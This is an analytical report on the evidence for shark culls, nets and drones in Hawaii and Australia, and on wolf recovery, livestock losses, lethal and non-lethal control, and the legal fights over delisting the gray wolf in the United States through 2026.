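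Hawaii ran six such programs up to 1976, killing 4,668 sharks at a cost of more than $300,000. Wetherbee, Lowe and Crow (1994), in *A Review of Shark Control in Hawaii with Recommendations for Future Research*, found no measurable effect on the rate of attacks. They also doubted official statements that the programs had reduced the number of large sharks near shore. Shark numbers change with the seasons, and crews had fished harder in some periods than in others, so a falling catch did not prove that fewer sharks were left.

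The review helped prevent the next cull. After more attacks in the early 1990s, legislators considered a bill to fund one, and the National Wildlife Federation's *A Killer Gets Some Respect* credits biologists with a large part in its defeat. One of them, Kim Holland, recalled that "we didn't know if shark control would do any good". Christopher Lowe, a co-author of the review, told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser in *Swimming with sharks* (2015) that he had testified against another proposal in 1998.

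### Why the effect is so hard to measure

A shark cull with "no measurable effect" could still have greatly reduced the risk of a fatal attack. Suppose a coast averages one fatal shark attack a year, and a cull halves the risk. If attacks occur independently, the Poisson distribution puts the chance of a year without a fatal attack at e⁻¹, or 37%, without the cull and e⁻⁰·⁵, or 61%, with it. A first year without a fatal attack is therefore weak evidence that the cull is working.

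Ten years is not enough either. On average, there would be ten deaths without the cull and five with it. Only a count of four or fewer would rule out luck at the usual 5% level. A cull that halved the risk would produce a count that low only 44% of the time, so a decade of records would miss the effect more often than not. Even the 44% is optimistic, because it assumes that the old death rate is known exactly and that nothing else has changed. Counting bites instead of deaths gives larger numbers, but bites also rise and fall with the number of people in the water.

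Culls also look more effective than they are, because governments start them after an unusually bad run of attacks, and such runs tend to end with or without a cull.

### Western Australia's baited lines

Sharks killed ten people in Western Australia in the ten years to November 2013, as many as in the previous 90 years, and seven of the ten died in the last three and a half years. After the death on November 23, the state government decided to set drum lines, which are baited hooks hung from buoys and anchored to the seabed. From January 25 to April 30, 2014, contractors kept up to 60 of them about a kilometer off popular beaches around Perth and in the south-west. The contractors had orders to kill any white, tiger or bull shark at least three meters long and to release other animals that looked likely to survive.

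The catch, as set out in the Western Australian Government's *Western Australia Shark Hazard Mitigation Drum Line Program*, was almost entirely tiger sharks.

| Species | Caught | Died |
| --- | --- | --- |
| White shark | 0 | 0 |
| Tiger shark | 163 | 64 |
| Bull shark | 1 | 0 |
| Shortfin mako | 5 | 4 |
| Other sharks | 3 | 0 |

The tiger sharks averaged 2.7 meters, and the largest measured 4.5. Fifty met the three-meter limit. Another 14 died although they were under it, most of them before the crew reached the hook. The government had expected to kill only 10 to 20 tiger sharks.

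According to SBS News' *More than 170 sharks caught on WA drumline*, white sharks were responsible for Western Australia's recent fatal shark attacks, but the drumlines caught none. This did not surprise the government, whose biologists thought white sharks were more common off that coast in winter and spring, when the water is colder. The government had scheduled the lines for the months when most people swim. That timing makes sense if sharks are equally dangerous all year, but much less sense if the most dangerous ones are mostly elsewhere during those months.

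The trial cost A$1.28 million, according to a statement from the premier, Colin Barnett, in *Review recommends drum lines stay for 3 years* (2014), on the state's shark safety website, SharkSmart. The following calculation values preventing a death at A$6 million, purely for illustration. At one death a year, the whole state would expect 0.27 deaths in 14 weeks, and the lines would have had to prevent 79% of them to cover their cost. At two deaths a year, the rate of the worst years, they would have had to prevent 40%. This calculation omits the benefit of preventing injuries and the harm of killing sharks. But the lines covered less than 1% of the state's coast, though a busy part of it, and did not catch the species that had been killing people.

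Ministers relied more on the claim that the policy reassured the public. In SharkSmart's *Figures support shark mitigation strategy* (2014), the fisheries minister, Ken Baston, said it was restoring confidence among beachgoers, but admitted that "we will never know" whether the hooked sharks would have hurt anyone. Relief from fear is a real benefit if people feel it, but Baston offered no survey of swimmers. He cited only a fall in beach closures from 131 to 93, for a season in which the lines were absent until late January.

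### How the program ended

The government then proposed three more summers of drum lines, with limits of 25 white sharks, 900 tiger sharks and 10 bull sharks. The state's Environmental Protection Authority received 6,751 submissions. In September 2014 its *Western Australian Shark Hazard Mitigation Drum Line Program 2014-2017* advised against the proposal because of the white shark, which Australian law protects as a vulnerable species. State biologists estimated that 3,400 to 5,400 white sharks lived off the south-west and judged the risk to them negligible. A reviewer from CSIRO, the national science agency, replied that this estimate rested on unchecked assumptions, such as the original number of white sharks. The government withdrew its proposal in October, as SharkSmart's *2014 Lethal Drumline Trial* records.

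The advice was very cautious. Commercial fishing boats were already catching about 100 white sharks a year by accident, so a limit of 25 over three years would have added roughly 8% to that catch. The regulator accepted that the risk might be negligible, but it required the government to show "with a high degree of confidence" that the population would remain viable. This put the burden of proof on those who wanted to kill the sharks, which is defensible when a loss might be permanent and the benefit is doubtful.

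Many submissions raised the question of whether the lines made anyone safer, but the law gave the authority no power to consider it, so it did not affect the decision. If the white shark had been common, the program could have passed this review without anyone testing whether it worked.

### The "Jaws effect"

In "The Jaws Effect", the political scientist Christopher Neff, who now publishes as Pepin-Neff, explained why officials turn to culls by comparing policy in Western Australia with the 1975 film *Jaws*, in which a police chief hunts down a shark that is killing swimmers. Neff argued that politicians borrow three beliefs from the film: that sharks bite people on purpose, that such encounters are fatal, and that killing the shark ends the danger. This story gives officials an immediate explanation, whereas scientists need time to investigate a death and may conclude that it was an accident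 nobody could have prevented. If neither the shark nor the swimmer is at fault, voters may blame the government. Blaming a "rogue" shark gives voters another culprit and lets officials respond by hunting it.

Some of the record fits. The belief that shark encounters are fatal is false, since 56 of the 65 people bitten in 2025 survived. The speed of the response also fits, because lines were in the water off Western Australia nine weeks after the November death.

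Hawaii was hunting sharks 16 years before *Jaws* came out, and New South Wales had been netting them since 1937, so the film can't have started the practice, though it may have made it easier to defend. Western Australia's trial and Baston's admission also don't match the film's plot very well. The trial set hooks for any large shark of three species, on the theory that fewer large sharks near a beach means fewer bites. That theory may be wrong, but it doesn't assume that sharks bite people out of malice.

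Neff later went further, calling lethal programs "a scam to defraud the public for mere political gain" in a University of Sydney (2019) article. That claim is hard to reconcile with his finding that the public gives little support to killing sharks. The premier's department received 286,000 emails and letters about the 2014 trial, many of them form letters, and Neff describes the protests as the largest ever held against shark culling. Fear of blame explains the decision better than political opportunism does, since a government might reasonably expect more trouble from a second death after doing nothing than from the protests.

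### The case for nets and lines

Australia's two long-running shark control programs have a better claim to success than either cull. New South Wales hung nets off Sydney's beaches in 1937, and for the rest of the century only one person died from a shark attack at a netted beach. Queensland began using nets and drum lines in 1962 and had no fatal attack at a protected beach until 2006. Sharks can swim around the nets, so if the nets work, they do so by catching enough large sharks to make the area safer. When the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization reviewed the subject, these two programs and a similar one in South Africa were together catching about 2,500 sharks a year.

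Supporters can fairly say that Hawaii was a poor test of this approach, because its crews fished on and off for 17 years, while nets and lines stay in place season after season. Small numbers are also less of a problem over such long periods. If a group of beaches had averaged one death every three years, the same rate would produce about 20 deaths in 60 years, and chance alone would almost never reduce that to one.

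Deaths may also have fallen because lifeguards became more common over the same decades and doctors got better at treating blood loss. Swimmers in 1995 often survived bites that would have killed them in 1935. To measure the effect of the nets alone, researchers would need similar beaches without nets, but governments chose which beaches to protect because they were busy or had already had attacks. The death record is consistent with nets working well or contributing little. The nets certainly also drown dolphins, turtles and harmless sharks. Western Australia chose hooks over nets partly for that reason, and caught only seven rays and a blowfish besides the sharks.

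The programs also do not prevent every death. Charlize Zmuda, a 17-year-old surf lifesaver, died after a shark bit her at Bribie Island, Queensland, in 2025. The coroner found the state's plans adequate but warned that nets and drum lines are not an impenetrable barrier (*Shark attack plans ‘adequate’ despite teen girl’s death*, The Queenslander, 2026).

### Australia in 2026

In January 2026 a bull shark mauled a 12-year-old boy in Sydney Harbour, and he died in hospital days later. Authorities closed dozens of beaches that month after four attacks in two days, according to AsiaOne's *Surfer killed in shark attack in Australia's New South Wales* (2026). Sharks killed three spearfishing divers within four weeks in May and June. On December 6 a surfer in his twenties died at Narooma, south of Sydney. By then Australia had recorded five fatal attacks in 2026, against an average of two to three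 a year since 2000, according to Newsday's *A surfer was killed in a suspected shark attack in southeastern Australia* (2026).

With an average of 2.5 deaths a year, chance alone would bring five or more in about one year in nine. The chance of this happening in both years of any given consecutive pair, as it did in 2025 and 2026, is one in 85, which suggests that the risk may have risen. The Australian government believes attacks are increasing because more people use the coast, and the Florida museum adds that more white sharks may be gathering near surf beaches. The figures for the two years are not quite comparable, though, because the File counts bites on spearfishers as provoked. The 2025 figure of five deaths excludes provoked bites, and the same rule would probably exclude the three divers from the 2026 figure.

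In June, a shark, probably a white, critically injured a 34-year-old woman at Coogee, a Sydney beach where no drone was flying because of the airport nearby. The main policy response was another A$34 million for drone patrols, which brought New South Wales's shark program to A$120 million over two years, according to Xinhua's *Australia's NSW boosts shark surveillance after Sydney beach attack* (2026). About 70 beaches will have drones all year, with trials of software that spots sharks automatically. Non-lethal methods elsewhere include spotters in Cape Town, a Brazilian program that tags and releases the sharks it catches, and full enclosures at some sheltered beaches, which keep sharks out but would not survive heavy surf.

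Drones do not harm sharks, and a government can ground them if they prove useless, but they may still be poor value. The New South Wales program costs A$60 million a year. If preventing a death is valued at A$6 million, the program would have to prevent ten deaths a year to justify its cost on that basis alone, which is four times the average number of shark deaths in the whole country. To be worth the money, it would have to get most of its value from reducing injuries, helping swimmers in other kinds of trouble and calming beachgoers.

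SBS News reported in *How can we reduce shark attacks while also protecting marine ecosystems?* (2026) that experts dismissed the calls for a cull that followed the attacks. But the state's premier, Chris Minns, would not rule out killing bull sharks, which the law does not protect. Such a cull might reduce the danger in the harbor, but it would not have protected the woman at Coogee if the shark that bit her was a white shark.

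## The return of wolves and the livestock they kill, 1974 to 2026

The federal government listed the gray wolf as endangered in 1974, and wolves from Canada soon began to recolonize the West on their own. One pack denned in Glacier National Park in 1986, according to *The Good, Bad and Ugly, Depending on Your Perspective* (2016). By 1994 about five packs lived in northwest Montana, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Final Environmental Impact Statement Completed on Wolf Reintroduction in Yellowstone National Park* (1994). To speed recovery, the Service caught wolves in Canada and released them in Yellowstone and central Idaho in 1995 and 1996. By 2005 Montana, Idaho and Wyoming had more than 1,000 wolves.

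Wolves are still spreading in some states. Washington and Oregon both counted more of them in 2025 (Wallace 2026, *Wolf populations rise in Washington and Oregon*). Idaho's latest count fell by about 100 to 1,129, and state officials want to reduce the population to about 500 through hunting and trapping (Corbin 2026, *State officials say Idaho’s wolf population dropped by about 100 wolves*).

### Forecasts and results

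Before the releases, the Interior Department estimated that wolves would kill 156 of the 720,000 sheep and cattle in the two areas each year. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that an official of the National Cattlemen's Association called the estimate "patently absurd".

At first the government's forecast was largely accurate. For central Idaho, it expected a recovered population of roughly 100 wolves to kill about 10 cattle and 57 sheep a year. The Nez Perce Tribe, which ran the recovery program in Idaho, reported confirmed losses averaging 14 cattle and 50 sheep a year from 1999 to 2001, when the state already had more than 100 wolves. Around Yellowstone, the government expected wolves to kill 20 to 28 animals in the first two years, and they killed 12. In 1997 they killed 74, but one female was responsible for 56 of them, all sheep.

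The forecast proved too low in the long run because it assumed only about 200 wolves. By 2012 the three states had 1,585 wolves, which killed 184 cattle and 461 sheep, according to the official counts in Kompaniyets and Evans (2017), *Modeling the relationship between wolf control and cattle depredation*. These losses were four times the forecast, but each wolf killed an average of about 0.4 animals a year, half of what the government had expected. The counts include only confirmed losses, so if investigators missed half of the kills, the forecast per wolf was about right.

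The forecast for Mexican wolves, a smaller subspecies released in Arizona and New Mexico from 1998, was much further from the recorded kills. The government expected 100 wolves to kill between one and 34 cattle a year. In 2020 investigators confirmed 133 kills by an estimated 186 wolves, according to The Intercept's *Cry Wolf*. Either the forecast was far too low or investigators were blaming wolves for cattle that died of other causes.

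### How many animals wolves kill

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) asks livestock owners how their animals died. The Humane Society of the United States' *Government data confirm that wolves have a negligible effect on U.S. cattle* (2019) reports the results for 2014 and 2015. The Humane Society has sued to keep wolves protected, but the figures come from the owners. In Idaho, Montana, Oregon, Washington and Wyoming, owners blamed wolves for the deaths of 4,359 cattle, which was 0.04% of the cattle in those states and 1.3% of all cattle deaths. Illness, weather, difficult births and other causes unrelated to predators accounted for 93% of cattle deaths. Owners also blamed wolves for the deaths of 589 sheep, which was 0.04% of the sheep and 0.7% of sheep deaths.

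Bolster and Aldhous (2026) also concluded in *Trump Targets Big Bad Wolves* that wolves kill few cattle. They reported that ranchers supported ending federal protection for wolves but were losing money because the government had lifted tariffs on foreign beef.

Statewide percentages understate the risk to herds that live near wolves. Only about 18% of Montana's cattle are in the western part of the state, where the wolves are. If all the cattle deaths that Montana owners blamed on wolves happened there, the loss rate in that area was about 0.13%, compared with 0.02% statewide. That is still far below the 2% of cattle that died of illness and similar causes.

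Federal and state investigators confirmed far fewer wolf kills than owners reported.

| State | Cattle killed by wolves in 2015, according to owners | Confirmed by investigators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Idaho | 1,347 | 35 |
| Montana | 906 | 41 |
| Oregon | 1,415 | 3 |
| Washington | 110 | 7 |
| Wyoming | 581 | 75 |
| Total | 4,359 | 161 |

The two counts measure different things. USDA surveys a sample of owners, accepts most of their answers without checking them, and scales the results up to the whole state. Investigators can confirm a loss only if someone finds the carcass and reports it, so the confirmed count is a minimum. The Humane Society nevertheless treats it as the true figure and the survey as an exaggeration.

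Ranchers never find many of the carcasses, because cattle on summer range may go unwatched for weeks and scavengers eat the remains quickly. For *Effects of Wolves on Livestock Calf Survival and Movements in Central Idaho* (2003), Oakleaf, Mack and Murray fitted calves with radio transmitters so that they could find the ones that died. They estimated that ranchers might find as few as one in eight of the calves that wolves killed. This estimate is based on a handful of deaths in rugged forest, and ranchers probably find a larger share on open ground.

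Multiplying Wyoming's 75 confirmed kills by eight gives 600, close to the 581 that owners reported. But the same correction gives 1,288 for all five states, less than a third of the owners' total, and only 24 for Oregon. Oregon had about 110 wolves at the time, so each would have had to kill 13 cattle a year to match the survey. Missing carcasses can explain much of the gap in some states but not in Oregon, where most of the total may come from a few mistaken answers that the survey scaled up. The survey certainly contains mistakes, because owners in six states, including Arkansas and Georgia, reported losing cattle to grizzly bears, which do not live there.

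Investigators also make mistakes. To tell a kill from a scavenged carcass, a careful investigator skins the carcass and looks for bleeding under the bites, which shows that the animal was alive when it was bitten. In New Mexico, investigators often relied on the spacing of tooth marks, although coyotes, cougars and dogs can leave the same spacing. They confirmed one wolf kill from a month-old piece of hide. Robert Gosnell, who directed USDA's animal health agency in the state for a year and a half, told The Intercept that his staff were "rubber-stamping" ranchers' claims. Gosnell was not a neutral witness, because he had fallen out with the agency and sued it. He said that investigators from northern states who reviewed the reports also rejected them.

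One New Mexico ranch had 48 of its 49 claims confirmed between 2018 and 2021. In the early years of wolf recovery in Idaho, investigators attributed only 12 of 34 reported attacks to wolves, according to the Nez Perce Tribe. The ranch's high confirmation rate, together with the weak evidence in the files, suggests that some of the 133 livestock deaths attributed to Mexican wolves in 2020 had other causes. A high rate could also mean that ranchers report only clear cases.

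### Indirect costs and compensation

Wolves can also cost a rancher money without killing anything. Cattle watching for predators may eat less and conceive less often, and someone has to spend time checking on them. *Crying Wolf?* (Ramler and colleagues, 2014) examined calf weights at 18 ranches in western Montana and found no measurable effect from having wolves nearby. On ranches with a confirmed wolf kill, however, calves averaged 22 pounds lighter at sale, which cost a typical ranch about $6,700, several times the value of the dead calf. In 2025, researchers at the University of California, Davis published much higher estimates, with a single wolf causing $69,000 to $162,000 in direct and indirect losses. They modeled the cost of lighter calves and fewer pregnancies in an area where 72% of wolf droppings contained cattle DNA. Some of that beef could have been carrion, as with the coyote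 stomachs that the Biological Survey examined in the 1920s, and most wolves eat far less of it.

Losses are also very uneven. They can take a year's profit from the few ranches where a pack has learned to hunt cattle, even when they barely change the state average. In 2025, California and federal officials killed four wolves from the Beyem Seyo pack after months of mounting losses in the Sierra Valley (Wallace, 2025, *CA wolves removed after unprecedented depredations*).

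Compensation spreads that cost. When the Yellowstone and Idaho releases began, the government offered ranchers nothing and relied on a conservation group, Defenders of Wildlife, to pay for dead livestock. Public programs now pay most of the compensation. The federal Livestock Indemnity Program recently raised its payment for predator kills to 100% of an animal's market value, according to the Salina Post's *USDA urges state to review wolf management policies* (2026).

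Most programs pay only when there is evidence that a predator killed the animal, so a rancher whose calves vanish or lose weight may get nothing. In part of Wyoming, the state makes up for missing calves by paying up to seven times the value of each calf confirmed killed. But higher payments give owners more reason to blame wolves for a doubtful death. The New Mexico ranch with 48 confirmed claims received an average of more than $1,000 per claim, and nearly $70,000 from the indemnity program in 2020.

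An alternative is to pay ranchers for having wolves on their land, regardless of how many animals they lose. Nobody then gains by blaming a wolf for a death, and a rancher who prevents losses keeps the money. California has tried such payments alongside ordinary compensation. Both kinds of payment move the cost of losses to taxpayers, much as Wagner proposed for coyotes in 1972, but they reduce the harm wolves do only where they pay for better protection.

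### Does killing wolves reduce losses?

Government agencies usually respond to repeated attacks on livestock by killing predators. *Effects of Wolf Mortality on Livestock Depredations* (Wielgus and Peebles, 2014) tested whether this reduces losses by comparing the number of wolves killed each year in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming with confirmed livestock losses the next year, from 1987 to 2012. Each additional wolf killed was associated with 5% to 6% more dead cattle and 4% more dead sheep. Losses fell only when people killed more than about a quarter of the wolves in a year. Wielgus and Peebles suggested that killing wolves breaks up packs, so more pairs breed, and that pairs tied to a den kill more livestock.

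Wolves, wolf killings and livestock losses all rose for most of that period, so they would look related even if none affected the others. In *Wolf Lethal Control and Livestock Depredations*, Poudyal, Baral and Asah (2016) reanalyzed the same data with a term for the upward trend, and the result reversed. Each wolf killed was associated with 1.9% fewer cattle and 3.4% fewer sheep lost the next year, although sheep losses were 2.2% higher in the year of the killing.

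Kompaniyets and Evans then published a third analysis of the cattle data. Like Wielgus and Peebles, they found that losses were higher when agencies killed more wolves, but they attributed this to the growth of the wolf population, because more wolves killed more cattle and agencies responded by killing more wolves. In their model, killing wolves began to reduce losses only when the population stopped growing quickly, after about 24 years. They also found that Poudyal and colleagues' result reversed when they added differences between the states and a curved time trend to that model, so that killing wolves again appeared to increase losses.

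Three teams drew three different conclusions from the same table of state totals. Those totals probably cannot show how killing wolves affects livestock losses, because killing a wolf in northern Idaho does not protect a calf in the south of the state.

Bradley et al. (2015), in *Effects of Wolf Removal*, looked instead at individual packs that had attacked livestock. Compared with leaving a pack alone, killing some of its members reduced further attacks by 29% over five years, and killing all of them reduced attacks by 79%. Critics object that the data are not public and that the method counts the time a territory stands empty as time without attacks. The lack of public data is a serious problem, but the second objection is weaker because ranchers benefit from having no wolves nearby.

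If the 79% figure is right, a rough rule is that removing a pack can be proportionate if it attacks livestock repeatedly, but not if it kills at the average rate. Killing one wolf cost the government an average of $9,617 in Idaho, so removing a pack of six would cost about $58,000. If cattle are worth $2,000 each, for illustration, removal pays for itself over five years only if the pack would otherwise have killed more than seven a year. At the average rate for 2012, six wolves killed two or three animals a year, including sheep.

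Killing wolves on one farm might also shift attacks to neighboring farms. Santiago-Avila, Cornman and Treves (2018) compared lethal and non-lethal responses to wolf attacks in Michigan. According to their published correction, killing wolves was associated with a 27% lower risk of another attack at the site and a 78% higher risk up to 5.4 kilometers away. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish whether killing wolves harms neighbors.

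### Public hunting

Hunters kill whichever wolves they come across, usually months after the grazing season. In *Elusive effects of legalized wolf hunting on human-wolf interactions*, Merz, Clemm von Hohenberg and colleagues (2025) studied whether this hunting helps ranchers, using county records from Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington for 2005 to 2021. Idaho and Montana allowed hunting from 2009, with interruptions, while Oregon and Washington did not allow it outside tribal land. The researchers mainly compared the change in livestock losses in counties where hunters killed wolves with the change over the same years in counties where hunters killed none, which cancels out influences common to all the counties.

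Each additional wolf that hunters killed was associated with 1.8% fewer livestock losses in the same year (95% confidence interval 0.2% to 3.3%). Counties lost an average of three animals a year to wolves, so hunters had to kill about 20 wolves to save one animal. In a county with five losses a year, they had to kill about 11. If investigators confirm only one in eight of the livestock that wolves kill, the benefit could be eight times larger, but in an average county that would still be less than one animal saved for every two wolves killed.

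Merz and colleagues found no effect in some of their models. The result also lost statistical significance when they used only data from 2012 onward, when wolf numbers were fairly stable. They had no reliable count of wolves in each county. This could hide part of hunting's benefit, because counties with more wolves tend to have both more hunting and more losses. None of their models showed that hunting reduced the number of wolves that government agencies had to kill.

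Public hunting costs a government little because hunters do the work and buy licenses, so it could pass the test of proportion as a way of protecting livestock, but only if the public puts very little value on the wolves. Killing a much larger share of the wolves might protect more livestock. Wielgus and Peebles, like Merz and colleagues, suggest that losses fall substantially only when killing is heavy. Idaho plans to more than halve its wolves, which may show whether they are right.

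### Guard dogs, flags and fences

The non-lethal methods include guard dogs, night pens, riders who stay with the herd, and fladry, a line of hanging flags that wolves are reluctant to cross. Treves, Krofel and McManus (2016), in *Predator control should not be a shot in the dark*, searched for studies from North America and Europe that had compared farms using a method with similar farms not using it, or losses before and after its use. They kept 12 tests, rejected another 12 as flawed, and left out Wielgus and Peebles because that study did not properly account for the spread of wolves over time.

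Of the seven tests of lethal methods, two found fewer losses afterwards, three found no difference and two found more. Of the five tests of non-lethal methods, four found fewer losses and one found no difference. The only studies that assigned farms to a method at random were of guard dogs and fladry. Guard dogs reduced losses to both wolves and coyotes, while fladry reduced losses to wolves but not to coyotes.

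This evidence is better than any for killing, but there isn't much of it. The review counts studies without weighing the size of their effects, and it combines wolves with bears, lynx, cougars and coyotes. Only two of the tests of lethal methods involved wolves. Bradley et al. found a large benefit, while a study in Slovenia, where hunters had killed about a quarter of the wolves each year, found none. Treves and colleagues recommended suspending lethal methods until rigorous trials show that they work, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to kill predators. That is reasonable for routine killing across a region, but a rancher who is losing cattle to a pack every week can't wait for a trial.

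Non-lethal methods have practical limits too. Wolves get used to fladry within a few months, and cattle scattered over thousands of acres are hard to fence or guard. California spent months trying to drive the Beyem Seyo pack away from cattle before killing its members. But in the states with wolves, an average of only 18% of cattle producers and 20% of sheep producers used any non-lethal methods, according to USDA data compiled by the Humane Society of the United States. A bipartisan bill in Congress would provide up to $20 million a year for non-lethal methods, as Chaney (2026) reports in *Wildlife conflict bill would fund non-lethal tactics to protect livestock*.

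### Did wolves restore Yellowstone?

Supporters of wolves have also made doubtful claims. The best known is that wolves repaired Yellowstone's vegetation through a trophic cascade, an effect that passes down the food chain from predators to plants. While wolves were absent, elk ate young willows and aspens before they could grow tall. After wolves returned, the elk herd in northern Yellowstone fell from about 19,000 to under 4,000 by 2013, and some of the trees recovered. If wolves caused the recovery, killing them also does great harm to vegetation, which ranchers' accounts leave out.

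In *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction* (2025), Ripple and colleagues reported that the average volume of willow crowns at 25 streamside sites grew by about 1,500% between 2001 and 2020. They reported that this effect was stronger than in most cascades studied elsewhere.

The ecologist Daniel MacNulty and colleagues replied in *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (2025) that Ripple and colleagues had calculated willow volume from plant height and then used height to explain volume, which guaranteed a strong relationship. The sites measured in early and late years also differed, so part of the growth could reflect measuring different willows. MacNulty had found a similar problem in earlier work on aspen. Researchers had measured the tallest young trees in each stand, which made the recovery look at least four times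 as large as a random sample did.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Hobbs and colleagues followed willows along small Yellowstone streams for 20 years (*Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, 2024). They fenced some plots to keep elk out and built small dams on some to raise the water table, as beavers do. Willows grew tallest in plots with both a fence and a dam. Most willows in plots with neither stayed short, although wolves had been back since 1995. The researchers think the loss of predators had changed the streams themselves: elk ate the willows, beavers left because they had no food or building material, and without dams the streams cut deeper and the ground dried out.

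Wolves probably helped some willows and aspens, but bears, cougars, human hunters and drought also reduced the elk, so nobody can credit the whole recovery to wolves. The weak recovery is a reason to expect less from bringing wolves back, but also to be more careful about wiping them out, because if Hobbs and colleagues are right, some of the damage from their original removal remained after they returned.

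## The loosening of wolf protection, 2009 to 2026

The recovery plan for the Northern Rockies called for at least 30 breeding pairs and 300 wolves for three years running. By the end of 2008 the region had more than 1,600 wolves, and the federal government wanted to delist them, or remove them from the list of species protected by the Endangered Species Act.

The argument over delisting has continued ever since, and both sides often confuse whether wolves are endangered with whether killing them would protect livestock. Under the Act, the Fish and Wildlife Service must decide whether a species is in danger of extinction, or likely to become so, in all or a significant portion of its range. It has to use the best available data on the species alone, so the number of calves that wolves kill is legally irrelevant. A healthy wolf population also doesn't show that killing wolves would save many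 calves.

### Delisted by Congress, relisted by judges

The Service delisted wolves in Idaho and Montana in 2009 but not in Wyoming, where state law let people shoot them on sight across most of the state. In 2010 a federal judge in Montana struck down the delisting rule because the Act did not allow the Service to protect only part of a population. In April 2011 Congress passed a budget rider that ordered the Service to reissue the rule and barred courts from reviewing it. This was the first time Congress had removed a species from the list. Wyoming's wolves lost federal protection in 2012, regained it in 2014 after a lawsuit and lost it again in 2017.

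The first Trump administration then tried to delist gray wolves nationally. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Trump Administration Returns Management and Protection of Gray Wolves to States* (2020) announced their "successful recovery" and the return of their management to state and tribal agencies. In February 2022 a federal court in California vacated the delisting rule, finding that the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had relied on the two large populations, around the Great Lakes and in the Northern Rockies, without properly analyzing the threats to wolves elsewhere. Gray wolves are therefore still listed as threatened in Minnesota and endangered in most other states, but are not listed in the Northern Rockies, according to the Service's *Gray Wolf Recovery News and Updates*.

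The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Service Announces Gray Wolf Finding and National Recovery Plan* (2024) acknowledged that by early 2024 courts had invalidated five of the six rules the Service had completed on the wolf's status. The judges reviewed the Service's reasoning and did not necessarily find that wolves were about to disappear. They objected at least partly because the Service had not considered how delisting one population would affect wolves nationwide.

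In the latest ruling, in August 2025, a judge in Montana set aside part of a 2024 finding by the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service that western wolves did not need protection. According to CPR News' *No national recovery plan for gray wolves* (2025), the judge ruled that the Service was wrong not to protect them. The Service, which lost the case, says the judge did not dispute that western wolves had recovered.

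The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had promised to answer the courts' objection with a first national recovery plan by December 12, 2025. Five weeks before the deadline, its *Recovery Planning Exception Findings for the 44-State and Minnesota Listed Entities* (2025) concluded that listing was "no longer appropriate" and that a plan would therefore serve no purpose. In December the House passed a bill to reissue the 2020 rule and again bar courts from reviewing it. Lauren Boebert (R-Colorado) sponsored the bill, and Tom Tiffany (R-Wisconsin) co-led it. Cattle groups welcomed the vote, according to RFD-TV's *Cattle Groups Applaud House Passage of Livestock Protection Bill*, but the bill has not become law.

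### Is the wolf still at risk?

The Service's evidence that gray wolves are safe from extinction is fairly strong. The contiguous states have more than 6,000 of them, connected to a much larger population in Canada. The Service modeled the western and Great Lakes populations under continued hunting, disease and lethal control, and found that both were likely to shrink at first and then survive for at least 100 years. The western forecast assumes that states keep their existing management commitments, which legislatures can change.

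Opponents of delisting say that avoiding extinction is not enough. When the 2020 rule came out, Collette Adkins of the Center for Biological Diversity, a conservation group that has repeatedly sued the Service, argued that the Act also requires recovery in other suitable places, such as the southern Rockies (Earthjustice). The Service concedes that wolves are unlikely to recolonize the East beyond the Great Lakes, because people would kill them on the way. It considers this acceptable, since the Great Lakes wolves can persist without spreading. Critics take it as evidence that recovery is unfinished. Further wolf counts won't settle the dispute, because the two sides disagree about what Congress meant by "a significant portion of its range".

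Mexican wolves are in a much weaker position. In January 2026, a House committee approved a separate bill to delist them. RFD-TV's *NCBA* (2026) carries a statement from cattle producers who support the bill, claiming that the population has "grown well beyond recovery goals". That is true of the 1982 goal of 100 wolves, but the current plan requires the US population to average at least 320 over eight years, with another 200 wolves in Mexico. A conservationist quoted by Common Dreams put the population at 317 in 2026. Since it has been growing for years, its eight-year average must be well below 320.

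All living Mexican wolves descend from seven animals. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Mexican Gray Wolf Recovery Requires Three Science-based Reforms* (2026) reports that their genetic diversity is falling even as their numbers grow, and that some have inbreeding defects such as fused toes. The Center campaigns against shooting wolves, but the government's own plan also sets genetic conditions for delisting. Skabelund's *Advocates alarmed as states moves to downlist Mex Gray wolf* (2026) reports that Arizona's wildlife agency is preparing a petition to downlist the Mexican wolf from endangered to threatened, a more modest change than delisting.

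### What states did after delisting

Wisconsin quickly lost control of its wolf hunt in February 2021. State law requires a wolf season whenever federal law permits one. Officials planned to open the season in November 2021, but a hunters' group from Kansas sued, and a judge ordered the state to hold a hunt in February. The state set a quota of 200 wolves, with 119 for licensed hunters and 81 for the Ojibwe tribes, who chose not to kill theirs. Licensed hunters killed 218 in less than three days, 83% more than their share. Most used hounds, and the state had to give a day's notice before closing the season.

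By the next winter, Wisconsin's estimate of its wolf population had fallen by 14%, to 972. Adrian Treves, whose review of predator control found little good evidence for lethal methods, estimated with two colleagues that the population fell by 27% to 33% in the first months after delisting. Their figure was higher because they also allowed for about 100 unreported killings. Neither estimate suggests that the state's wolves were close to disappearing, but a quota protects a population only if officials can stop the hunt when hunters reach it.

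In 2021 Idaho removed its limit on how many wolves one person could kill, allowed hunters to chase them on snowmobiles, and funded private contractors to kill more. Montana legalized snares, allowed baiting and night hunting on private land, and let private groups reimburse hunters for their costs, a practice close to the bounty the state once paid. That winter, hunters killed about two dozen wolves from Yellowstone's packs after they left the park.

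Opponents warned that Idaho might kill 90% of its wolves, since the state was committed to keeping only 150. So far the population has fallen by only roughly a quarter, from about 1,500 at the time of the warning to 1,129 now, but the state plans further large reductions.

### The order of September 4, 2026

Pressure for another national delisting grew during 2026. On August 21, a group of industry bodies and nonprofits petitioned the Service for one (Cheuk 2026, *Property rights group petitions FWS to strip protections for gray wolves*). Two weeks later, President Trump signed an executive order on ranching that gave Interior Secretary Doug Burgum 90 days to determine whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves had met the criteria for delisting or downlisting, and to begin the process if they had. Burgum must also draft a recommendation for Congress. According to High Plains Journal's *Trump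 issues executive orders to examine barriers facing U.S. ranchers*, the Interior and Agriculture departments are to consider looser rules for compensation, and Interior is to consider a faster response, including "precision targeting", when wolves threaten people or livestock.

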